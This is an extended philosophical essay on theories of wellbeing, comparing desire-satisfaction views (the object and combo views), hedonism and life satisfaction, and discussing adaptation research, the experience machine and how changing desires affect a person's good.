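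Rabinowicz makes a related point about motivation. Suppose a man wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity, and nobody else is affected. His goal is to understand the theory, not to understand it provided that he wants to, and he may not care about having satisfied a desire. Rabinowicz thinks that when a well-informed, rational person is the only one concerned, the values a moral theory tells him to pursue should match his actual goals. This match can fail on the combo view, though not on the object view.

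He also adapts an argument that Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, used against hedonism. Butler observed that self-love can't be satisfied unless a person already wants particular things. In the same way, someone whose only desire was for her desires to be satisfied would have no desires to satisfy. Rabinowicz complains that the combo theorist relies on people's ordinary desires while denying that the things they desire have any value. He finds it hard to see why getting what we want should be the only thing of value if what we want is always worthless.

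That complaint is stronger against a theory of what makes the world good than against a theory of wellbeing. A mother may see nothing good about a plastic dinosaur and still think it is good for her son to get the one he longs for. The label "objective list" is not much of an objection to the combo view by itself, either. The view still respects the spirit of Railton's resonance constraint, because every good it lists includes one of the person's own desires, so nobody benefits from things she is completely indifferent to.

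Van Weelden thinks that whether a theory is subjective depends on how it explains a thing's value, not on where the valuable thing is. So he doesn't think the combo view is more subjective than the object view just because it places every basic good at least partly in the mind, though he can see why someone might. He supports this with a theory from the philosopher Donald Regan, a follower of Moore, on which the only basic goods are certain mental states, such as the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Regan thinks these states are good absolutely, not because anyone wants them, so his theory isn't subjective even though its basic goods are all in the mind.

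Combo theorists therefore cannot appeal to anyone's attitudes to explain why satisfied desires are good. They have to treat the goodness of satisfied desires as a basic fact, as hedonists treat the goodness of pleasure. This will disappoint anyone who was drawn to desire theory by the idea that things matter because we care about them.

### Ends that are good on a condition

On the object view, Evangeline's desire explains why the meeting is good for her, but it is not part of what is good. Van Weelden compares this to the philosopher Mark Schroeder's account of reasons. In Schroeder's example, Ronnie likes dancing, and there will be dancing at a party. According to Schroeder, Ronnie's reason for going is that there will be dancing. His desire to dance explains why this is a reason for him, but it is not part of the reason.

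A possible objection is that the meeting's value then depends on something outside the meeting. Van Weelden thinks this is an objection only if one assumes that basic prudential value must be a kind of intrinsic value, and that intrinsic value always rests on a thing's own properties. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. He adds that prudential value is relational on any theory. Even an objective list theorist must say that something good *for Evangeline* stands in some relation to her, so it should not be surprising if her attitudes matter. This shows that prudential value can depend on a relation, but not that the relation must be desire. An objective list theorist can say that the relation is simply that the good thing occurs in her life.

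The object view relies on Korsgaard's point that an end can have extrinsic value. She thought that philosophers who overlooked this wrongly concluded that if a thing is good only on condition that people find it pleasant, it must be a mere means to pleasure. On her view, it may be good as an end, with pleasantness as the condition. A desire theorist can likewise say that a thing is good as an end on condition that someone desires it.

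Much of the support for this position comes from examples, which Tucker collects in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* in order to reject them. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, and they might list it among the things they have always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. But nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold. Kagan's example, from 1998, is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests that the world is richer for having it and that we could reasonably value it for its own sake. Diana's dress is a similar example.

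Tucker argues that none of the three can have final value, even by the standards of the philosophers who use them. For the pen, his argument goes as follows:

1. If the pen has final value, this is because it had instrumental value in bringing about emancipation.
2. It had instrumental value only because something else, emancipation, was valuable.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else is valuable.
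4. But a thing has final value only if it does not owe its value to the value of something else.
5. Therefore, the pen does not have final value.

The coat fails in the same way, because its value depends partly on its usefulness in keeping out the cold. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that the dress is valuable just because it belonged to Diana. Tucker answers that its value would have been different if she had been a villain, so it must depend on the value of her life and actions. He reaches the same result with two other accounts of final value. On one, things have final value if it is fitting to care about them for their own sake, and on the other, if they contribute directly to the value of the world. He thinks the value of the pen, the dress and the coat is really sentimental.

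A blog post, *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), replies to Tucker that the pen's final value depends on the kind of care it deserves, not on why it deserves it. If it is fitting to want the pen to survive, and to want this other than as a means, then the pen has final value, even if the explanation mentions emancipation. A commenter objected that a patient wants an X-ray to show no broken bone, and wants this as a sign of health rather than as a means to it, but nobody would say that the X-ray has final value. The reply was that any equally informative sign would do just as well as the X-ray, whereas nothing could replace the pen, and that we care about the pen in addition to caring about emancipation. This is a good answer for anyone who already feels that the pen matters in that way, though the commenter was not sure that anyone should.

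Desire theorists need not settle the argument about the pen, because Tucker's reasoning does not apply to their case. He excludes things that owe their value to the *value* of something else. Evangeline's meeting owes its value to her desire, but an object theorist need not say that the desire itself is valuable. The meeting will be good for her even if the desire is silly and not worth admiring.

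Korsgaard's original theory was more open to the objection. In 1983 she held that the things people choose get their value from a rational will that is itself good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that she has since given up the idea that whatever confers value must already have it. The pen, the dress and the coat are therefore poor models for a desired thing. If these examples fail, desired things could still be final goods, but the object view would need some other argument.

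### Dorsey's argument from resonance

Dorsey offers an argument of this kind against Moore's principle that value for its own sake rests only on a thing's intrinsic properties. It does not depend on pens or dresses, and Tucker sets it aside for that reason. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether something resonates with people, in the sense that they endorse it, can help to explain why it is valuable.
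2. A person's endorsement of a thing is not one of that thing's intrinsic properties.
3. On Moore's principle, only a thing's intrinsic properties can explain the value it has for its own sake.
4. So anyone who accepts Moore's principle must deny that endorsement helps to explain such value.

Dorsey thinks that resonance is too important to give up, and concludes that Moore's principle is far too restrictive.

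A follower of Moore may deny that resonance matters in this way. Many objective list theorists do, since they think knowledge is good even for people who have no interest in it. Someone who wants to keep both Moore's principle and resonance can instead adopt the combo view, on which the valuable thing is the whole made up of the endorsement and what the person endorses. The endorsement is then internal to the valuable thing, so value can depend on endorsement without violating Moore's principle.

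According to Van Weelden, Dorsey rejects this option because the combination may fail to resonate with the person even when the thing she wants does. Dorsey's argument therefore depends on the same premise as the objection about Evangeline. Moore's principle and resonance conflict if the basic good itself has to be something a person cares about, but a combo theorist can keep both if the basic good only has to contain something she cares about.

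### Chess, umbrellas and the source of value

Rabinowicz tries to defend the object view without giving up as much to Moore. He thinks that a desired thing can have intrinsic value even though the value comes from desire. This depends on distinguishing what *constitutes* a value, or gives rise to it, from what the value *supervenes* on, which is the features that make the thing valuable. Someone who cares about the rainforest would justify her view that it is valuable by pointing to features of the forest, such as the variety of its species, and not to her own desire, although on Rabinowicz's view this desire and others like it give rise to the value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accuse Korsgaard and Kagan of overlooking this distinction when they infer that a value cannot be intrinsic because it comes from our desires.

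He draws an analogy with chess. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, retells it with a white rook on a1, a black queen on a7 and nothing between them, so the rook may take the queen. Whether it may do so supervenes on the position, because a pawn in between would make the move illegal. But the position determines this only because of the rules for how rooks move, and those rules are a social convention, not part of the position. On Rabinowicz's view, desires are like the rules, and the features of the rainforest are like the position.

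Moore's test can be applied to the chess game. In a world where rooks move only one square at a time, the rook may not take the queen in an exact duplicate of the position. Being a legal move is therefore not an intrinsic property of the move and the position, as Moore understood "intrinsic". If value depends on desires in the way that legal moves depend on rules, an exact duplicate of the rainforest will lack the original's value in a world where nobody wants it to survive. Calling the desire a "constitutive ground" would then only rename the dependence Moore described.

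Rabinowicz accepts that the analogy fails here, and credits the point to the philosopher Sven Danielsson. He prefers another analogy, suggested by Krister Bykvist. Suppose an umbrella is one metre long. A convention fixes what "one metre" means by reference to an external standard, such as a metal bar in Paris. In a world where the bar is longer, people would describe the umbrella as less than a metre long. But when we describe their world in our own words, we say the umbrella is still one metre long, since it has not shrunk.

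Rabinowicz thinks that words for value work in the same way. Our actual preferences determine which things count as valuable in every possible world, including worlds where people want something else. If we want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody would care about it, then it is valuable in that world too. McNaughton and Garrard note that philosophers treat colour similarly when they say that people's actual responses determine what counts as green in every possible world.

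This version avoids the problem of Moore's duplicates, because a duplicate rainforest keeps its value wherever it is. But Danielsson asked in what sense this value depends on preferences if it would stay the same when the preferences changed. Rabinowicz modified his position in response, and says that value is relative to a perspective. The rainforest is valuable in every possible world relative to our preferences, and car parks are valuable in every possible world, including ours, relative to the preferences of people who care only for car parks.

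Rønnow-Rasmussen says that on a position like this, value does not vary from the first-person perspective but does vary from a detached observer's. Moore would have insisted on the observer's perspective. He objected to resting value on a response because people might have responded differently, and that remains possible on Rabinowicz's account.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman raised a further difficulty. If our desires make the rainforest valuable even in a world where nobody wants it, then the rainforest in that world has the property of being wanted *in the actual world*. A critic can say that its value supervenes on this property, which is a relation to something outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not find this attractive, because the properties on which value supervenes are supposed to be ones that people could give as reasons, and a person who acts for the rainforest's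 own sake does not give her own desire as a reason. This is a fair description of how people justify their values, but it does not remove the dependence on desire that Moore objected to.

The metre analogy has a worse consequence for a theory of wellbeing. Imagine a world in which Evangeline has never been interested in William Shatner and happens to share a lift with him. Suppose her actual desire to meet him is so unconditional that it covers even this case. If actual desires fix what is good for her in every possible world, the meeting in the lift is good for her, even though she is entirely indifferent to it. Desire theories were meant to rule out exactly this sort of benefit.

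McNaughton and Garrard conclude that Rabinowicz's version of the object view is not a theory of welfare, since it allows even a world without preferences to be valuable. Rabinowicz considers it an advantage that a beautiful landscape in an uninhabited region can be good without being good for anyone. But he reports Torbjörn Tännsjö's objection that the view is really an objective list combined with a theory about where the value of the items comes from. Rabinowicz replies that there is no sharp line between such a theory and a claim about what is valuable. Defenders of either view can thus be accused of having an objective list, the combo theorist for holding that satisfied desires are good whatever people think of them, and Rabinowicz for holding that the rainforest stays good when nobody wants it.

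van Roojen (1996) shows how to bring the object view back to wellbeing. He suggests that the things a person desires might themselves make up her good, as John Stuart Mill allowed that virtue can be part of the happiness of people who desire it. If the world were different and she wanted other things, those other things would make up her good instead. On this version, the meeting in the lift does nothing for an Evangeline who has no interest in Shatner.

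But the value of the meeting then varies with her desires, so it is extrinsic in Korsgaard's sense. Van Weelden can accept this, because he does not require basic prudential value to be intrinsic. Rabinowicz's distinction still helps him explain why Evangeline talks about Shatner rather than her own desires when she says what was good about the day. But the distinction does not make value on the object view both intrinsic and connected to what the person cares about.

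### Whether the choice makes a difference

The philosopher Eden Lin argues that the choice between the object view and the combo view does not affect how much wellbeing a desire theory assigns. Suppose Evangeline's desire to meet Shatner has a strength of 6, and her desire for sunshine that day has a strength of 2. She meets him, and it rains. On the object view, the meeting is worth 6 to her and the lack of sunshine is worth −2. On the combo view, wanting the meeting and getting it is worth 6, and wanting sunshine and not getting it is worth −2. The total is 4 on both views, because each satisfied desire brings one good whose size depends on the desire's strength. Either view can also require the desire and its object to coincide in time, so choosing between the views does not settle whether they must.

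The totals match only if both views use the desires Evangeline has in the situation under discussion. With the metre analogy the totals differ, because an uninterested Evangeline gains from the lift on Rabinowicz's version of the object view but not on the combo view. Someone who wants a theory of wellbeing has good reason to avoid Rabinowicz's version anyway.

Lin also examines the main arguments for preferring one view to the other, finds none persuasive, and concludes that there is no good reason to think it matters which one a desire theorist accepts. Van Weelden grants that the two views may agree about how well off everybody is, but he thinks a theory must also give the right explanation. He imagines that William Shatner wants each of us to have exactly what we want. The theory that our good consists in whatever Shatner wants for us would then assign everyone the same amount of wellbeing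 as a desire theory, but it would be absurd. The example shows that matching totals are not enough. It is less clear that it separates the object view from the combo view, since both say that Evangeline is better off because of her own desire and its satisfaction, not because of Shatner's wishes for her.

If the totals match, the objection about extrinsic value is somewhat weaker. The good is extrinsic on the object view and intrinsic on the combo view, but a person's life goes equally well on both. A critic may think that desire theories overrate the life of the man who wants the number of atoms to be prime, but the extrinsic value of the atoms can't be the reason, because his life gets the same score on the combo view. The critic has to argue that satisfying this desire should not count at all, and that argument applies to both views.

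## The case for happiness as a good that does not depend on what one wants

If a man wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and he is no better off when it is, something else must be good for him. Hedonists think it is happiness. He might be delighted to read that physicists have confirmed the number is prime. Hedonists would say that his delight is good for him, and that the news is good for him only because it delights him. More generally, they think happiness is a condition of the person that is good for her whatever she wants, and that the other things she wants are good for her only as far as they contribute to it.

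This position holds that happiness is good for a person whether or not she wants it, and that nothing else is fundamentally good for her. Many objective list theorists accept the first claim, since they list enjoyment alongside knowledge and friendship, but they reject the second. Only the second claim implies that the other things people want are good for them merely as means to happiness.

The claim that happiness is good whether or not anyone wants it is much easier to believe than the alternative. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), published by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that looks for effective ways to increase wellbeing, says that agony is bad primarily because of how it feels. It also points out that if pleasure were valuable only because people desired it, hedonism would be a kind of desire theory.

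Desire theorists can agree with hedonists that happiness matters a great deal, since nearly everyone wants to be happy. The two theories can disagree about someone who wants something else more. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* describes a painter whose poverty and repeated rejections make her miserable. She would be happier as an accountant, but she firmly judges that her life goes better as an artist. A hedonist has to say that she is wrong.

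### Three theories of what happiness is

"Happiness" sometimes means wellbeing, but here it means a psychological condition, as "depression" does. A theory of what this condition is does not establish how valuable it is. For example, someone could hold that happiness is pleasure and that caring about it is foolish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes three main theories of happiness. Hedonists about happiness identify it with a person's balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The philosopher Fred Feldman has defended this view at length, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman held a version of it. Life satisfaction theorists, such as Wayne Sumner, identify happiness with a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. Many social scientists favour this theory, partly because life satisfaction is quick to measure. As Plant notes, people need 30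 seconds or less to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Measuring their pleasure in detail can take 40 minutes, because they have to divide the previous day into episodes and score each one.

On the third theory, happiness is a person's emotional condition as a whole, including her moods and perhaps her tendency to fall into them. Its main defender is Daniel Haybron, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry. In *Happiness and pleasure* (2001), he objects that hedonism counts too many pleasures, since eating a cracker is pleasant but hardly makes anyone happier. He also objects that sadness can sometimes be pleasant. In *On Being Happy or Unhappy* (2005), he argues that the emotional view is probably better than both of its rivals.

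Theories of happiness disagree about whether some people are happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, though she occasionally breaks down in tears in quiet moments. Hedonists may have to call her happy, but she is not happy on the emotional view. A suffering artist who wholeheartedly affirms his life is happy only on the life satisfaction theory.

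### Honour, and what should be hard to take away

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that honour is too superficial to be the good that people are looking for, because it depends more on the people who give it than on the person who receives it. We expect the good to be a person's own and hard to take away from him. He adds that people want honour from sensible judges who know them, to be assured of their own excellence, so they must think that excellence is better than honour.

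The same complaint applies to many things people want. A woman who wants her football club to survive, for example, can lose it without changing at all herself. Her happiness seems to be more her own. But Aristotle uses the word usually translated as "happiness" to mean the exercise of one's faculties in accordance with virtue over a full lifetime, rather than a psychological condition. He thinks nothing human is as constant as this activity. His argument therefore gives more reason to value an excellent character than to value a good mood.

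Aristotle thought that happiness depends partly on fortune, because it is hard to act nobly without friends, money and some political influence, and great misfortunes can spoil even a good man's happiness. Priam, the king of Troy, prospered until old age and then met with disaster. Aristotle says that a happy man who suffers Priam's fate will never become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful, but he will not be truly happy either.

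Calling happiness more stable than the things people want could mean that the standard for what is good for a person stays fixed when her wants change, that happiness lasts, or that outside events do not disturb it. The standard can stay fixed while a person's happiness varies greatly, just as the kilogram stays the same while people gain and lose weight. If hedonism is true, it is true of someone who was cheerful at twenty and is wretched at sixty, even if she came to despise pleasure in between.

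Lasting longer does not make a good better in kind. Aristotle remarks, against philosophers who thought of the good as eternal, that a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day. A short happiness is still good while it lasts, and a hedonist needs only a fixed standard of what is good to say so. Whether happiness lasts and whether events disturb it are questions for psychologists.

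### What happens after a wedding or the loss of a job

Adaptation is psychologists' term for the tendency to get used to events. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen argued that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable, and that each person returns to a "set point" that depends on genes and personality. If they were right, happiness would be lasting and events would barely affect it. That would be a difficulty for the view that desired things are good only as means to happiness, because hardly any of them would do a person good for long.

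Twin studies give some support to the set point, since they put the heritability of happiness at around 0.5. But a heritable trait can still respond to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares happiness with height, whose heritability is typically estimated at 0.6 to over 0.9. Yet better living conditions have made Dutch men eight inches taller over the last 150 years.

The best evidence comes from panel studies, which question the same people year after year. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years to see how changes in marital status affected their life satisfaction. On average, people reacted and then moved back towards their earlier level. Those who got married were briefly more satisfied and then returned fully to it. But individuals differed a great deal,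 and people who reacted strongly at first remained far from their earlier level.

Lucas and Clark's *Do People Really Adapt to Marriage?* reports the objection to the finding about marriage that many couples live together before the wedding. If living together had already made them happier, the earlier level of happiness was too high a baseline, and returning to it would not show that the relationship had stopped benefiting them. Another objection is that the finding conflicts with analyses of birth cohorts from a nationally representative sample.

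Men and women may also recover differently after a break-up. In *Dissolution of Non-cohabiting Relationships and Changes in Life Satisfaction and Mental Health*, the estimated drop in life satisfaction just after a break-up was 0.40 for men and 0.18 for women on the same scale. The women returned to their earlier level within a year, while the men recovered somewhat over the following years but stayed significantly below theirs.

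Unemployment seems to affect life satisfaction for longer. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* reports on 355 East Germans of the same age, whom researchers questioned about unemployment from 1996, when they were 23, until 2016. Half of them had been affected by unemployment at the start. In all 16 measurements, those who had never been unemployed were the most satisfied, and those who had been unemployed repeatedly were the least. The differences were small to medium, and they remained in 2016, when only 2 per cent of the group were out of work. Because the study compares different people, some of the gap may have existed before the unemployment, if dissatisfied people are more likely to lose their jobs. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people adapt quickly and completely to unemployment.

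Disability used to be the standard example of how well people adapt, largely because of a much-cited study by Philip Brickman and colleagues of lottery winners and people with spinal cord injuries. That cross-sectional study compared people at one time and did not follow them through the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think the early claims were exaggerated and disability can have substantial and lasting effects on happiness. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes Richard Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter".

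Group averages can make happiness look more stable than it is, because some people's gains can offset other people's losses. In *The stability of life satisfaction in a 15-year follow-up of adult Finns*, the average satisfaction of 9,679 adults fell only slightly over the 15 years, but individuals may have changed much more.

Nearly all of these figures concern life satisfaction, and feelings may respond to different events. In a worldwide Gallup survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, household income correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings of their lives, but only 0.17 with positive feelings and −0.09 with negative ones. So a loss of income might affect a person's mood less than her satisfaction with her life. But the feelings were most closely related to things such as having family and friends to count on and being treated with respect, both of which, like honour,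 depend on other people.

Happiness lasts only to some extent, and events can disturb it for years, so it is not generally more lasting or secure than the things people want. A woman who comes to understand the theory of relativity, as she wanted to, may hold that understanding much more securely than her good mood. If happiness is the more stable good, it must be because the standard for what is good for her does not change with her wants.

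### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked, challenges the claim that only happiness is fundamentally good for people. Hedonism implies that a woman who plugs in permanently will have a better life if the machine gives her more pleasure than reality would. Most people would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers take their refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism.

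A woman might refuse to use the machine for several reasons that have nothing to do with her own wellbeing. She might think she has a duty to look after her children. The Happier Lives Institute suggests removing this reason by imagining that you are the last person alive. She might also doubt that the machine would work.

Or she might be attached to the life she already has. To separate this from an attachment to reality, we can reverse the example. Suppose she learns that she has been in the machine for years and that her job, her house and her friends are all simulated. She can leave, but she will wake up in a life she knows nothing about. If she would rather stay, someone whose life is real might likewise be refusing the machine to keep what is familiar. This weakens the objection but does not refute it. Even if she stays, she may well think she has lost something in discovering that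 her friends never existed, whereas a hedonist would say she has lost only the pleasure she got from not knowing.

Hedonists can also reply that refusing a deceived life shows what people want, which they deny settles what is good for them. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) similarly thinks that a deceived life can be high in wellbeing and that we judge it unfavourably because it does badly in other ways, such as dignity or achievement. But many parents would hesitate to choose such a life for their child even when thinking only of the child's own good, which suggests that concern for dignity and achievement is not easy to separate from concern for the person.

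Replacing pleasure with another kind of happiness does not avoid the problem. Plant points out that the machine could also make its user judge that her life is going superbly. Presumably, it could also give her a calm and confident emotional condition.

Sumner responds by counting only authentic happiness, which must be informed and autonomous. A man who is content only because he does not know that his partner is unfaithful fails the first condition. The second excludes contentment that comes from manipulation, such as that of a slave who has taken on his master's values. This answers the experience machine objection, but it makes the value of happiness depend on facts outside the person, such as whether a partner is faithful. Authentic happiness is therefore not intrinsically good in Korsgaard's sense, and it does not meet Kagan's condition that a benefit must make a difference in the person.

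Anyone who holds that happiness is good by its own nature must therefore accept that life in the machine can be good for the person in it. Kagan's distinction between a person and her life makes this a little easier to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a user of the machine might be doing well even though her life is quite sad. But then some of the things people want matter as more than means to happiness, unless how her life goes is of no concern to her.

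### Whether pleasure is a matter of desire

Heathwood objects to the claim that happiness is good independently of what anyone wants, arguing that pleasure itself consists partly of desire.

Heathwood starts from the variety of pleasures. A massage, a fine wine and a quiet evening share no single sensation, and a masochist enjoys sensations that most people find painful. He concludes that pleasure is most fundamentally an attitude. A sensation is pleasant when the person who has it takes pleasure in it, and she can also take pleasure in things that are not sensations, such as a friend's success.

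This attitude always comes with a belief. Nobody can be pleased that her friend has succeeded without believing that the friend has succeeded. Heathwood thinks that two separate basic attitudes could not be tied together in this way, so being pleased must be made up of belief and something else. That something else, he argues, is desire:

A person is pleased that p = she wants p for its own sake, and at the same time she believes that p.

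The belief need not be true. Al Gore was delighted for a time on election night in 2000 because he thought he had won.

One objection is that people often get what they want without enjoying it. Heathwood once wanted a sugary cereal that he had loved as a child, but hated it when he tasted it. He replies that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, as his wish to spit it out showed. He also wanted to floss his teeth, and knew that he was flossing them, but did not enjoy it. That desire does not count, because he wanted to floss only for the sake of his teeth. People also enjoy things they did not want beforehand. Heathwood's wife once began to massage his shoulders while he was working, and he enjoyed it although he had not been thinking about massages. But he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them, and would have said yes if she had asked whether to go on.

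If Heathwood's account is right, hedonism and one form of desire theory are the same theory, because both say that the same state of mind is good for people. Hedonists describe that state as pleasure, and the desire theory describes it as believing that one is getting something one wants for its own sake.

Pleasure would then resemble the good on the combo view, except that it would combine a desire that p with the belief that p rather than the fact that p. Pleasure could still have intrinsic value, since the desire is part of it, but a person who wanted nothing could not feel any. A good can therefore be intrinsic and still depend on what the person wants.

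The argument is less convincing for bodily pleasures than for being pleased about a friend's success. Heathwood could naturally have said that he wanted the massage to continue because it felt good, which suggests that the feeling came first and produced the desire. His examples show that enjoying and wanting go together, but this would also be true if people wanted sensations to continue because they were enjoying them. The argument from belief is also weaker here, since a baby in a warm bath seems to feel pleasure without having beliefs about it.

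*Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) describes the alternative, on which pleasure is a positive feeling tone that people may experience whatever their attitudes are. This does not require every pleasure to contain the same sensation. Pleasantness might be a way in which experiences vary, as loudness is a way in which sounds vary. A trumpet and a waterfall can be equally loud without having another sound in common. People can only check whether a massage and a quiet evening share this tone by attending to their own experience, and they disagree about what they find.

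Even if Heathwood is right about what pleasure is, hedonists can still hold that its value is partly independent of desire. A puritan who disapproves of pleasure may still enjoy her dinner, and the enjoyment is good for her whether or not she wants to be a person who enjoys things. Fanciullo classes this kind of hedonism as an objective theory, so long as the value lies in experiencing the attitude and not in what the attitude is about. But on Heathwood's account the puritan must still want the taste of the food, and her pleasure would end if she lost all interest in it.

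### Whether life satisfaction is a desire theory in disguise

Life satisfaction depends on the person's own standards more obviously than pleasure does. Plant argues that the theory that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction is really a desire theory. Parfit had distinguished local desires, such as wanting a drink, from global desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. A global desire theory counts only global desires.

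Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply is plentiful, so the addict satisfies this desire every day. A theory that adds up satisfied desires seems to imply that addiction improves his life. A global theory avoids this result, because hardly anyone wants to lead an addict's life.

Plant asks how anyone could judge their life as a whole except by comparing how it goes with how they want it to go. If there is no other way, being satisfied with one's life amounts to having one's global desires fulfilled. One objection is that satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas a desire can be fulfilled without the person knowing. Plant answers that each theory has some versions that depend only on the person's state of mind and others that also depend on the facts. Sumner requires the satisfied person to be correctly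 informed, while Heathwood's desire theory requires only that people believe they are getting what they want.

It is still doubtful that the theories are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cancer patient who thinks he is worse off than before his diagnosis but is more satisfied with his life, because he has come to value gratitude and fortitude. Plant can avoid this objection by saying that the relevant judgement is about how well one's life is going, not whether it is good enough. That brings the judgement closer to global desire, but further from what people ordinarily mean by being satisfied.

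Plant's main objection to both theories, which he calls automaximisation, also seems to affect them differently. If a person's verdict settles how well her life is going, she can make it go perfectly by deciding that it does. Plant reports having done this himself. But a woman who wants above all to be a good parent cannot fulfil that desire by deciding that she has. She would have to replace it with an easier one, and people usually cannot change their deepest desires at will.

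The case for happiness does not depend on whether the two theories are identical. A person's judgment of her life depends on her standards, which may be different at a funeral than at a school reunion. Raibley (2013) notes in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* that on a life satisfaction theory, the value of someone's life could change dramatically from one instant to the next, and that she could improve it by lowering her standards. So life satisfaction cannot provide a standard that stays fixed when a person's wants change.

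It also leaves out creatures that never judge their lives. A dog in pain does not think that its life as a whole is going badly, so the view implies that setting fire to the dog would not reduce its wellbeing, which Plant finds unacceptable. Pleasure and pain do not require such judgements, which is a good reason to think that at least some of what is good or bad for anyone is how things feel.

### Pleasure as a feeling

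Hedonism about felt pleasure is the theory that treats happiness as good in itself and independent of desire. On this theory, a pleasant feeling is good because of what it is like, and it would be just as good for someone who had no desire for it.

Happiness on the emotional view may also be good for a person whatever she wants, because she can be calm or cheerful without wanting anything in particular. But this depends on why a good emotional condition is good for her. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, says that it helps to fulfil her nature, and he counts only authentic happiness as part of this fulfilment. Its value is then independent of her desires, but it still depends on things outside her if authenticity requires her to be right about her circumstances. Someone could instead say that a calm or cheerful condition is good in itself, but would then have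 to accept that it is good in the experience machine as well.

Treating happiness as good for people whether or not they want it has a drawback. Heathwood imagines people who want peace and quiet instead of pleasurable sensations, and who have exactly what they want at every moment. If pleasure is a feeling they lack, hedonism implies that they are not very well off. A hedonist may reply that peace and quiet feels pleasant, which is often true. But if it doesn't feel pleasant to these people, the hedonist must say they would be better off with feelings that don't interest them. Railton's resonance constraint was meant to rule out goods of that kind.

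## What happens to the good when desires change

Desire theorists make a person's good depend on her desires, which avoids prescribing goods she doesn't care about. But if a woman longs for something in January and has lost interest by the time she gets it in June, a desire theorist has to decide whether her earlier longing or her present indifference determines its value to her. As with the skydiver's jump, the thing itself has not changed, so any value it has lost was extrinsic in Korsgaard's sense.

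Heathwood reports that the philosopher Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in 1979 but had concluded by 1982 that every version has an incurable defect, because none can deal with unstable desires. Brandt argued for this in "Two Concepts of Utility", his essay in *The Limits of Utilitarianism*. He turned instead to a happiness theory, which he thought gave a coherent account of how to do another person good.

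Heathwood explains the difficulty with two cases. Suppose that all his life he has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his taste changes for good and he wants easy listening. If all his desires count, however old, decades of wanting rock and roll will outweigh one week of wanting easy listening, and his friends should play him music he no longer wants to hear. Counting only what he wants at the moment also has a problem. Suppose that today he wants to play pushpin, a simple children's game, but from tomorrow until he dies he will want poetry. Someone who went only by today's desire would give him a lifetime of pushpin.

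Some desire theorists appeal to the desires a person would have if she were better informed or more rational. Heathwood complains that writers bring in such ideal desires to solve every problem, and he doubts that they are stable enough to solve the problem of changing desires. A man who knows everything about both kinds of music can still tire of one of them.

### When a satisfied desire does someone good

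A desire and the event that satisfies it can occur at different times. *Well-Being at a Time* (Bradley 2016) gives the example of a man who wants humans to visit Mars. They do so in 2400, centuries after his death. It would be absurd to say that things are going well for him then.

His death makes this case special. Suppose instead that a thirty-year-old man wants people to colonise Mars, and wants this for its own sake. By fifty he has lost interest, though he has nothing against the idea. The first colonists land when he is sixty. If the landing benefits him, we should be able to say when.

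Desires about the past raise the same question in reverse. In an example from Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Helen sings karaoke as a student and doesn't care how well she sings. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wishes that she had sung well back then. In fact she did, though she doesn't know it. Philosophers have given six main answers about when people in these situations benefit:

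| The person benefits | The man who lost interest in Mars | Helen, who sang well |
|---|---|---|
| When she has the desire (Dale Dorsey, Donald Bruckner) | At thirty | At fifty |
| When the desired thing happens (H. E. Baber) | At sixty | As a student |
| At whichever time is later (Eden Lin) | At sixty | At fifty |
| At the two times taken together, but at neither alone (Duncan Purves) | At thirty and sixty together | As a student and at fifty together |
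| When she has the desire, but only if the thing is not still to come (Choo) | Never | At fifty |
| Only when desire and thing coincide (Heathwood, Forrester) | Never | Never |

Dorsey places the benefit at the time of the desire because he thinks nothing can be good for a person at a time when she doesn't care about it. This has the odd result that the man was better off at thirty because of a landing that was still thirty years away. Bradley imagines a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult, and few people would say that her later success gave her a wonderful childhood.

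Bruckner defends the same view with a pair of examples. Olivia wants, all day, to work all day, and she does. In the morning she is already getting what she wants, although this depends on what happens in the afternoon. Paul wants, all day, to submit a paper by six o'clock, and he does. Bruckner thinks that if Olivia's morning can go well because of her afternoon, so can Paul's. Bradley replies that in the morning Olivia is getting something she wants, while Paul is only going to get what he wants later.

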